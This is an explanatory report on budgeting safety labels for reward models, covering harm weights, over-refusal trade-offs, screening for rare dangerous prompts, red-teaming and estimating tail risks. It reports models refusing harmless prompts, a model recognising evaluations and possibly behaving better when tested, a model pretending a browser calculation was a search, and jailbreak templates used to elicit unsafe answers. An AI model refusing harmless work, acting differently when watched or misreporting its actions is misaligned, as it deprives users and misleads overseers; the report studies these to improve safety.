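Harm-weighted allocation measures dangerous requests more precisely than worst-group allocation does, and it worsens the overall estimate much less. However, it cuts medical and legal advice to 220 labels, because errors there have a weight of 1, which treats a wrong dose as no worse than a clumsy joke. A developer who sets only one weight in effect sets the others to 1. Raising the weight for medical and legal errors to 10 would give that stratum about 1,340 labels and reduce dangerous requests to about 3,740.

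### Who sets the weights, and how much do they matter?

The weights express how bad different outcomes are, so statistics can't supply them. Leaving them to the developer alone is awkward, because a company loses customers when its model refuses harmless questions, while much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on people who never used the product. There is a good case for consulting outsiders, such as specialists in the danger and people it would affect, and for publishing the weights so that others can dispute them.

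The allocation responds to the weight on dangerous requests as follows, with all other weights at 1:

| Harm weight | Labels for dangerous requests | Share of money | Standard error, overall | Standard error, dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 1% | 0.22 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1,140 | 9% | 0.23 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 6,200 | 51% | 0.31 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 11,100 | 91% | 0.74 points | 0.5 points |

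Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cuts the standard error for dangerous requests by two-thirds and increases the overall standard error by only 0.01 points, so people who disagree about whether the weight should be 10 or 1,000 can still agree that 125 labels are too few. Going from 100 to 1,000 is a poor trade-off unless the developer really believes the higher weight is right.

Small mistakes in the weight matter little. If the true weight is 100 and the developer plans with 50 or 200, the variance of the harm-weighted error is about an eighth above its minimum. Planning with 10 or 1,000 raises the variance to three times the minimum, and ignoring harm raises it to 25 times. A developer who knows only that the weight lies between 10 and 1,000 could plan with 100, which keeps the variance at most 69% above its minimum over the whole range.

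Averages inside a stratum can mislead, however. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests concern weapons that could kill thousands and should get a weight of 100,000, while the rest should get 10. The average weight is then about 1,010. The formula would put nearly all the money into dangerous requests, but 99% of those labels would go to the less harmful kind, so the weapons requests need their own stratum.

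### A guaranteed minimum

A developer who cannot settle on weights can guarantee every stratum a minimum number of labels and divide the rest of the money by the cost-optimal rule. The developer can set the minimum from the precision they want, without running a pilot, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 0.5. For example, 625 labels always give a standard error of 2 percentage points or less, since 0.5/√625 = 0.02.

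With a minimum of 1,000 labels per category, dangerous requests get exactly 1,000, as does medical and legal advice, at a combined cost of $20,000. The remaining $28,700 buys 14,700 labels for everyday conversation and 3,500 for coding. The overall standard error is 0.25 points, compared with 0.22 at the optimum, and the standard error for dangerous requests falls from 4.5 to 1.6 points. Most of the loss in overall precision comes from the expensive medical and legal labels. A minimum for dangerous requests alone would cost $4,000 and leave the overall standard error at 0.23 points.

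This looks like the best default for measurement. It avoids the worst outcomes of the cost-optimal rule while giving up little, and anyone can check whether the developer followed it. Like worst-group allocation, though, it becomes expensive if the developer creates many small strata.

### From measuring errors to reducing them

Harm weights are also easy to use when allocating training labels. In the learning-curve rule, they multiply the share of prompts, so that nₕ ∝ (gₕWₕaₕ/cₕ)^(1/(b+1)). With a weight of 100, dangerous requests get about 5,820 labels if the curves are steep (b = 1) and 7,290 if they are flat (b = 0.3). Those labels take 48% and 60% of the budget respectively, not far from the 51% that dangerous requests take for measurement.

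Worst-group allocation works poorly for training. The natural version minimises the highest error rate instead of the largest uncertainty, which gives nₕ ∝ aₕ^(1/b). Dangerous requests would get about 3,990 labels if the curves are steep. If they are flat, dangerous requests would get about 9,840 and everyday conversation only 46. If part of the highest error rate reflects disagreement among raters, the rule can put almost the whole budget into one stratum without lowering its error rate much.

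A theorem about rare events in logistic regression helps explain why the number of labels in a rare stratum matters more than the size of the whole dataset. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. Each observation contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. When the event is rare, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the total information is roughly proportional to the sum of p over all observations, which is the expected number of events. If a million car journeys include 500 accidents, the amount of information about what causes accidents is therefore on the order of 500, not a million.

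Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of rare events. Discarding most of the non-events loses no precision in the limit of large samples, as long as those kept still far outnumber the events. In the simplest case, where the features barely affect the risk, keeping k non-events per event multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/k, which doubles it for k = 1 and adds 10% for k = 10. Copying the rare events to balance the data adds computing time and can make the estimates less precise.

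The theorem doesn't apply directly to preference data. Dangerous prompts are rare there, but the outcome is which response the rater picks, and neither choice is rare. A similar conclusion follows from the Fisher information of a comparison, p(1 − p) × d dᵀ. Suppose one feature of the reward model matters only for dangerous requests, such as whether a response gives usable instructions for causing harm. In all other comparisons its entry in d is zero, so they provide no information about its weight. If the weight is 1 and the two responses differ by 1 on this feature, 125 comparisons of dangerous requests estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.20, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.07. Adding 20,000 comparisons of everyday conversations would not change either standard error.

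Other parts of the theorem do not carry over. Labels from other strata can be left out only for features they don't inform, and a reward model trained without everyday conversations would be bad at judging them. Many features, such as accuracy, also matter in several strata, so ordinary comparisons still help the model learn about dangerous requests. Rare prompts are easier to deal with in one respect than rare outcomes, which nobody can identify before observing them. A developer who can recognise dangerous prompts in advance can buy 100 more labels on them for $400, whereas doubling a uniform sample to get the same 100 would cost another $48,700.

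### How much safety data do models need?

Experiments that vary the amount of safety data mostly measure how often a trained language model gives harmful answers, not how often a reward model errs. In an early experiment for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data grew, average safety scores rose, the lowest-scoring responses gradually disappeared, and average helpfulness stayed constant. Meta scored the responses with its own reward models, so the result depends on their accuracy.

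*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small amount of safety data can be enough for simple requests. The researchers added 100 to 2,000 examples of safe answers to 20,000 general ones, and 500 to 1,000 of them, or 2% to 5% of the training data, substantially reduced harmful responses. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that about 1,000 safety examples were also enough for models that reason before they answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about as safe.

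Returns from adding safety examples diminish quickly in the most recent of these experiments. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, but 800 more examples reduced it only to 0.70%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so these rates are lower than they would be on unfamiliar attacks.

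Of the four studies that give a number of examples, all except *Llama 2* trained on example answers. The closest evidence on comparisons comes from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), which used direct preference optimization on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the model complied with 34.9% of harmful requests that used "refusal suppression", an attack that discourages the model from refusing. The original data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset, and a filtered version kept only prompts with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response.

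| Comparisons | Harmful compliance, original data | Harmful compliance, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

The first 100 comparisons had almost no effect with either kind of data. If reward models behave similarly, the 125 labels from the cost-optimal rule could be nearly useless for training, even though they are optimal for measuring the overall rate.

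With the original data, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons lowered compliance by 5.1 points. The last 23,000 or so comparisons lowered it by 2.3 points, and at $4 each they would have cost more than $92,000. A power law through the results for 1,000 and 63,094 comparisons has b ≈ 0.28, close to the flatter of the two learning curves in the running example.

Choosing the right comparisons helped far more than collecting more of them. About 2,000 filtered comparisons did as well as 40,000 original ones, and the filtered data showed no sign of diminishing returns. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no harmful compliance after training on the filtered set and 12.5% after training on the full original set. The table is limited as evidence about quantity because larger datasets also meant more training steps, and every result for 500 comparisons or more comes from a single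 run.

Guan and colleagues also give a reason not to create a separate quota for every kind of danger. Before safety training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 61% of requests about cybercrime under the same attack. Training on 787 comparisons about cybercrime reduced this to 42%, but training on 1,500 comparisons about physical harm reduced it to 25%. The difference in set size may explain part of the gap, but the larger set on a related topic still helped more than the smaller set on cybercrime itself.

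### Over-refusal

A model can become safer by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal, and they test for it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Llama 2* gives the example of a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. With the full set of safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but the rate was much higher on 210 prompts written to look dangerous. Such harmless requests are also rare, so an average over all prompts hides over-refusal just as it hides errors on dangerous requests.

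One-sided safety data can make over-refusal severe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained without harmless examples gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful prompts but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding harmless examples greatly reduced refusals but raised the rate of unsafe answers to between 4.0% and 7.3%. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar trade-off with preference training. Some ways of choosing the preference pairs produced a model that was safe on 100% of the safety test, but its accuracy on the over-refusal test dropped as low as 51.82%.

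The effect on refusals of harmless prompts varies between models. After training on the filtered comparisons of Guan and colleagues, the small Qwen model refused 69% of harmless test prompts, up from 48%, so its near-perfect safety score is less impressive than it looks. The refusal rate rose by only two percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell by two in Llama-3.1-8B.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and over-refusal most directly. They trained the same Llama model on 2,400 examples in three different mixtures. The safety examples paired harmful requests with safe answers, and the over-refusal examples paired harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The table shows averages over several public tests, which are much harder than the test set they used to choose the amounts.

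| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 safety, 1,200 over-refusal | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 over-refusal | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Compared with training on the even mixture, training on only the safety data prevents 2.3 unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests but causes about 29 more refusals per 100 suspicious but harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, safety-only training is better only if an unsafe answer is at least 13 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the harmless kind is ten times as common, an unsafe answer must be about 126 times as bad. A developer who considers an unsafe answer 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should therefore choose the safety-only data in the first case and the even mixture in the second.

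The developer can avoid much of this dilemma by buying more of both safety and over-refusal examples. On the easier test set, 1,200 safety examples alone gave 0.85% unsafe answers and 12.0% refusals of harmless requests. Adding 1,200 over-refusal examples raised unsafe answers to 1.10% but cut refusals to 1.40%. In the running example, harmless requests that look dangerous could be a fifth stratum with its own minimum of 1,000 labels. At $4 per label, this would raise the overall standard error from 0.25 to about 0.27 points.

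The content of the safety examples matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both together, using between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. Training on the reasons alone led to the fewest false refusals at every size. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) kept the same safety data but raised the proportion of examples in which the model first reflects on whether a request is safe, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. False refusals fell steadily, and safety did not decline.

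### Building preference pairs for both mistakes

Training a reward model requires comparisons that penalise both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless prompts. For its open model Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA constructed such pairs without asking anyone to judge them. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. NVIDIA got the unsafe responses by wrapping the prompt in known jailbreak templates, or by prompting models directly and keeping the responses that a safety classifier flagged. For a harmless prompt, the preferred response was an ordinary safe answer and the rejected one was a refusal induced by a template. Five open models wrote the responses, and NVIDIA picked one pair at random for each prompt.

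NVIDIA trained its reward model on these pairs and on human preferences from Arena and from HelpSteer3, which excludes harmful content. The developer with $48,700 could use similar pairs to cover the clear cases almost for free, and save the $4 human labels for prompts where whether the model should help is debatable, since a template can't settle those.

### Choosing safety examples by the features they cover

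If a few thousand examples are enough, it matters which ones the developer picks. Li and colleagues chose theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features, which often correspond to recognisable themes such as biological weapons or financial fraud. Their method has three steps:

1. Run safety prompts and general prompts through the model, and keep the features that are active more often on the safety prompts.
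2. Pick the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word.
3. Repeat until the set is full.

Dividing by the number of words prevents long prompts from ranking high simply because they activate more features. One of the first prompts picked has 17 words and covers fraud, legal loopholes and accountability, while one of the lowest-ranked has 212 words and repeats a single theme, violent protest.

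To test the method, the researchers used five ways of selecting prompts from the same pool, chose 1,200 prompts with each, and trained the same model on each set. Averaged over six tests, the share of unsafe answers was 13.1% with random selection, 12.2% when they grouped prompts by meaning and sampled from the groups, 10.9% with feature coverage alone and 8.9% with coverage per word. They did not report over-refusal for this comparison, so a general increase in refusals could account for some of the improvement.

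The final dataset combined 1,200 prompts chosen this way with 1,200 synthetic over-refusal examples. To create the synthetic examples, one model rewrote harmless prompts until a second, safety-trained model rejected them and a third still classified them as harmless. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of a sample of 200. Training the Llama model on the 2,400 examples balanced safety and helpfulness better than training it on any of the full public datasets tested, the largest of which had 262,000 examples. The model trained on the safest public dataset, which had 19,000 examples, gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the model trained on the 2,400, but it refused 49% of harmless requests instead of 28%.

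Selecting prompts to cover more features can still miss some dangers. The selected prompts covered 91.7% of the features that a language model labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a compact dataset may leave out some extreme scenarios. The method can also select only from prompts already collected, so a type of dangerous request missing from that pool will be missing from the training data too.

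## How are rare behaviours found, and how would one know they are covered?

A developer has to find 1,000 dangerous requests before labelling them. If 0.5% of prompts are dangerous, this means checking about 200,000 randomly chosen prompts. At 25 cents per prompt, having people check them would cost $50,000, which is more than the whole budget in the running example.

Many behaviours are rarer still. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a filter for harmful content. Of the user prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hate speech with threats. Finding 1,000 examples of hate speech with threats would take almost six million random prompts.

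### Screening prompts with a classifier

A cheap classifier can read every prompt and flag the ones that look dangerous, so that people check only those. Suppose it flags 80% of dangerous requests, and one in five of the prompts it flags is actually dangerous. To find 1,000 dangerous requests, the developer has to run it on 250,000 prompts, of which 1,250 are dangerous. It flags 5,000 prompts, and having people check those costs $1,250.

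The classifier misses the other 250 dangerous requests, which may well be the least familiar ones. If its training data contain only known attacks, it may overlook nearly every example of a new kind. AI judges sometimes fail to give a valid output on the most harmful prompts, so a developer who uses one for screening should treat an invalid output as a flag. Keyword searches also have gaps that are hard to predict. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception with the seemingly precise term "birth control", which returns results that lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

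Markov and colleagues combined a random sample of user data with texts that their current classifier scored as probably harmful and texts for which its scores were most uncertain.

| Category | Share of a random sample | Share of the combined selection |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate speech with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Across eight categories, the combined selection contained 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as a random sample of the same size. Over three rounds of training, it improved the classifier more than random sampling did. The experiment does not show how much the uncertain texts contributed, since picking high-scoring texts alone would increase the number of harmful examples. Even with a 22-fold increase, the roughly 2,000 texts selected in one round would include only about 13 threats.

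### Two-phase sampling

To learn what the classifier misses, people also have to check some prompts that it did not flag. In two-phase sampling, the developer first runs the classifier on every prompt. People then check flagged prompts at a high rate and unflagged ones at a low but nonzero rate. Each dangerous request they find counts as 1 divided by the probability that someone would check it.

Suppose people check all 5,000 flagged prompts and a random 2% of the 245,000 unflagged ones, a total of 9,900. They will find 1,000 dangerous requests in the first group and about 5 in the second. Each of the 5 counts as 50, so the estimated total is 1,000 + 5 × 50 = 1,250, or 0.5% of all prompts, with a standard error of about 110. Checking 9,900 random prompts instead would give a standard error of about 175 and find only about 50 dangerous requests. If people checked only flagged prompts, they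 would estimate 1,000 and could not tell from the data that this was too low.

The best split between flagged and unflagged prompts depends on what the developer needs. To estimate the total number of dangerous requests, Neyman's rule assigns about 2,000 checks to flagged prompts and 7,900 to unflagged ones, because there are 49 times as many unflagged prompts. This would lower the standard error from 110 to about 93, but people would find only about 410 of them instead of 1,005. A developer who mainly needs training examples should check every flagged prompt.

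A 2% check can still miss a rare kind of request. If 50 of the 250 missed requests belong to one new kind of attack, there is a 36% chance that the check finds none of them. Checking 5% would reduce that chance to 8% and cost about $1,840 more. Once people have found one example, the developer can search for similar prompts and retrain the classifier.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting to correct AI judges. Their method allows the probabilities to change as labels arrive, so the developer can improve the classifier midway. But the developer has to record the probability that applied to each prompt.

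### Red-teaming and synthetic prompts

Developers can also create dangerous prompts instead of waiting for users to send them. In red-teaming, people or AI models search for inputs that make a system fail. Ziegler and colleagues (2022, cited by Markov and colleagues) built a tool that helps people find a classifier's failures, as part of an effort to make classifiers reliable enough for high-stakes uses. Training on the failures made the classifier more resistant to attack. At OpenAI, red-teaming showed that the content filter gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

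Markov and colleagues corrected such errors with synthetic examples. They also had GPT-3 write their first examples of self-harm, randomly varying details such as the narrator and the type of text. Adding 69,000 curated examples, designed to correct biases about particular groups, raised a measure of accuracy on hate speech from 0.42 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. In another test, the classifier got worse when they added twice as many unchecked synthetic examples as they had labelled ones. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the second started from a large set of good labels.

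Red-teaming and synthetic prompts supply examples of failures but don't show how often they occur in normal use. If 40 of 200 attacks succeed, the 20% success rate depends on which attacks the team tried. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, so its results don't show how likely those failures are to occur naturally.

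In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used an AI grader to count misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with those after release. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before predicted the direction correctly in only 54% of the same cases. Across all the behaviours tracked, including ones that these prompts did not cover, the method was right in 84% of cases with a change of that size.

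Models can also recognise artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Developers should therefore use red-teaming to find failures and supply training examples, and use random samples of real use to measure how common the failures are.

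### When uncertainty-driven selection misses rare behaviours

Uncertainty-driven selection can overlook a rare behaviour when the model is confidently wrong about it. If a classifier gives a new kind of attack a 2% chance of being dangerous, the entropy of its prediction is only 0.14 bits, so people will check prompts scored nearer 50% first. The candidate pool may also contain no examples of the behaviour. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts is absent from a random pool of 10,000 about 90% of the time.

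Silcock and Löwe tested the danger of confident mistakes on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against religious groups. Each run started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. A selection rule then chose 1,000 more comments over ten rounds. They measured how much hate speech against other religions the trained classifier recognised. They ran a similar experiment on news articles, where the target class was half world news and half sport, and the starting examples included world news but no sport. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

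| Selection rule | Hate speech against other religions, found | Hate speech against Muslims, found | Sports articles, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 56% |
| Least confident prediction | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Largest disagreement between predictions | 9% | 23% | 87% |
| Least like the labelled comments or articles | 55% | 53% | 91% |

On hate speech, both uncertainty rules did worse than random selection. The last rule trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then picks the texts it rates most likely to be unlabelled. It does not use the main classifier's predicted probabilities, so that classifier's confident mistakes don't affect its selections. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted religions other than Islam.

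Silcock and Löwe attribute the uncertainty rules' failure to overconfidence. A classifier whose only hateful training examples target Muslims confidently labels other hate speech as harmless, so the rules rarely select it. Overconfidence seems to be only part of the explanation. Selecting the least confident predictions found about 27 hateful comments about other religions, compared with about 8 expected from random selection, yet the resulting classifier recognised fewer of them. It also missed 90% of the hate speech against Muslims. Perhaps the selected comments were too ambiguous for the classifier to learn much from.

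With the last rule, the classifier found more than three times as much of the omitted hate speech as with random selection, but its overall F1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.13. F1 combines how many hateful comments a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct. Both scores are low because more than four in five flags were wrong with every rule tested.

Selecting examples by uncertainty can work well when the rare class is easy to recognise. In the news experiment, the classifier needed only a few sports articles to identify the rest, and uncertainty rules clearly beat random selection. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, also found gains on datasets with classes of unequal size. In one test on types of question, labelling the 10% of the pool with the least confident predictions gave 91% average accuracy across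 classes, compared with 83% for random selection.

Zhang and colleagues' own method also uses the predictions of a large pretrained model, and they report that it needed less than half as many labels as the best alternative. However, the clearest gains were on images. With a tenth of the pool labelled, at least one existing method was more accurate than theirs on new data in all five text experiments. In one of these, the pretrained model was right only 27% of the time on its own, so its predictions were a poor guide to what to label.

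All of these experiments trained classifiers rather than reward models. They suggest that a developer should first collect examples of every known kind of danger and use uncertainty only to choose among similar prompts. Part of the budget should still go to random prompts and to prompts unlike those already labelled.

### What a clean test can show

Finding and training on rare cases does not prove that the model now handles them well. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer with probability p on each independent test. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

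p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Cost at $4 a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | $120,000 |

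A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 tests to establish a rate below 1 in 10,000. The tests must also be independent draws from the prompts that matter, because a thousand rewordings of one attack show little about other attacks.

Testing each stratum separately makes the bound more useful. If 0.5% of prompts are dangerous requests, a random sample of 30,000 prompts would include only about 150 of them. Even if all 150 received safe answers, the failure rate on dangerous requests could still be as high as 2%. Testing 1,000 dangerous requests and finding no failures would lower that bound to 0.3%. If such requests remain 0.5% of the total, failures on them would affect at most about 1 in 67,000 prompts.

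Rater errors matter more as failures become rarer. If raters wrongly call 1% of safe answers unsafe, 30,000 tests of a perfect model will produce about 300 false alarms. Someone has to review these before the developer can use the 3/n bound on the failure rate. If raters overlook 10% of unsafe answers, that bound rises to 3/(0.9n).

### Measuring very low failure rates

Measuring a low rate precisely takes many more tests than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random tests. They reduced the number by testing more often where failures are likely. Their method, which they applied to templates for mathematical word problems, has four steps:

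1. Test the model on random versions of a problem.
2. Find which names and numbers appear most often in the failures.
3. Generate more problems with these features, and repeat.
4. Weight each result by how likely the problem was under random testing, divided by how likely it was under the new method.

The method works because failures cluster. In one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer tests than random sampling, although the reduction was much smaller in some cases. It has to observe some failures before it can find a pattern, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. A program could check the answers in these tests, but judging whether a response is dangerous often takes a person.

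Failures can also be rare because the model gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

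To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its results depend on the AI judge that decides which answers are harmful.

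Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. Of 25 rewordings, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer raised it to 19%. One answer per prompt therefore cannot show that a particular request is safe, though it is enough to estimate an average over many prompts.

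Eshra and colleagues estimate rare failures in stages. They might keep the most severe tenth of the results, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. If three such stages each keep a tenth and 30% of the final prompts cause a failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive answers and needed as few as 200 tests of a model. However, the probability applies to artificial prompts that their method constructs, and they warn that it does not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

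### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer can also try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest probabilities followed a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew.

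If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer for the riskiest 1 in n prompts, then −ln Q(n) falls by roughly the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Between the two, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by a third twice more gives forecasts of about 5% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

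The researchers tested this on requests for instructions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 other prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were below the true value. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling many answers and judging them. A smaller test with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

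The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model's defences would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also argue that searching directly for bad prompts cannot fully replace the method, because such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

Forecasts for real products can be far off for some behaviours. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in ten million. For such cases, they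 suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in two-phase sampling.

### Training produces responses that nobody has labelled

Even if the labels cover every kind of prompt, they cover only the responses that raters saw. Training then makes the language model write different ones. When training maximises average reward minus τ times the distance from the starting model, the best possible result is

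new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/τ)

Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt once in 100,000 times. If raters judge 1,000 comparisons of its responses to that prompt, the answer has a 2% chance of appearing at all. Without a label for this answer, the reward model might mistakenly score it 2 points above all others. If τ is 0.2, training makes the answer e^(2/0.2), or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others, and the trained model gives it 18% of the time. If τ is 0.5, the factor is only 55, and the trained model gives the answer about 0.05% of the time.

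By the formula for effective sample size, 10,000 labels on the starting model's responses would be worth only about three labels on responses from the model trained with τ = 0.2. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the starting model's responses would not reveal the problem, because they hardly ever contain the harmful answer.

Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the most common training algorithm also limits how far the model can move in one update. But it measures each update from the previous version of the model, so many small updates can still add up to a large change.

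The developer therefore needs new labels on the current model's responses, both during training and before release. Prompts seem to stay useful for longer than labels. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from the period of GPT-5.2 instead of conversations from its own period, no misbehaviour's measured rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. A developer can have each new model answer the same good set of test prompts and pay only for new judgments. A developer without user data could start from public chats, since forecasts from a public collection in the same study were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

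### Keeping test labels for every stratum

Labels used for training are not a fair test of the reward model, because it has already been fitted to them. In the running example, the developer could reserve 250 labels per stratum for testing, for $6,250, or 13% of the budget. The standard error would be about 2 percentage points for everyday conversation, 2.5 for coding and for medical and legal advice, and 3 for dangerous requests. A uniform sample for the same money would include only about 13 test labels on dangerous requests, with a standard error of 14 points.

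Buying the test labels leaves less money for training labels, so the training set is smaller. With the learning curves used earlier, spending 13% less on training would raise the reward model's error by about 4% of its value if the curves are flat and 15% if they are steep. That increase seems acceptable, because without the test labels the developer could not tell whether the training labels for dangerous requests had worked.

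The dangerous prompts in the test must include some that the screening classifier missed. Suppose the reward model errs on 10% of the 1,000 dangerous requests that the classifier flagged and on 60% of the 250 that it missed. The error rate across all 1,250 is then 20%, but a test containing only flagged requests would give 10%. The developer can find missed requests through the random check of unflagged prompts, and should weight them as in two-phase sampling. Checking 2% of unflagged prompts would find only about five of the 250, so the developer would need to check many more to get a usable estimate for this group.

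The developer also has to check label quality separately for each kind of harm. Markov and colleagues found that overall agreement between raters and auditors was misleading, because nearly all randomly chosen texts were harmless and easy to label. So for each category they audited ten texts that raters had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier scored as probably harmful. This audit cannot find harmful texts that both the raters and the classifier missed.

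Repeated use makes a test less reliable. Suppose a developer runs n tests on each of 20 versions of a model and releases one that passes them all. If every version has a true failure rate of 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes every test by luck. The developer should therefore choose between versions with one set of prompts and test the chosen version on another. After training on a test prompt that the model failed, the developer should replace it in the test set with a new prompt from the same stratum.
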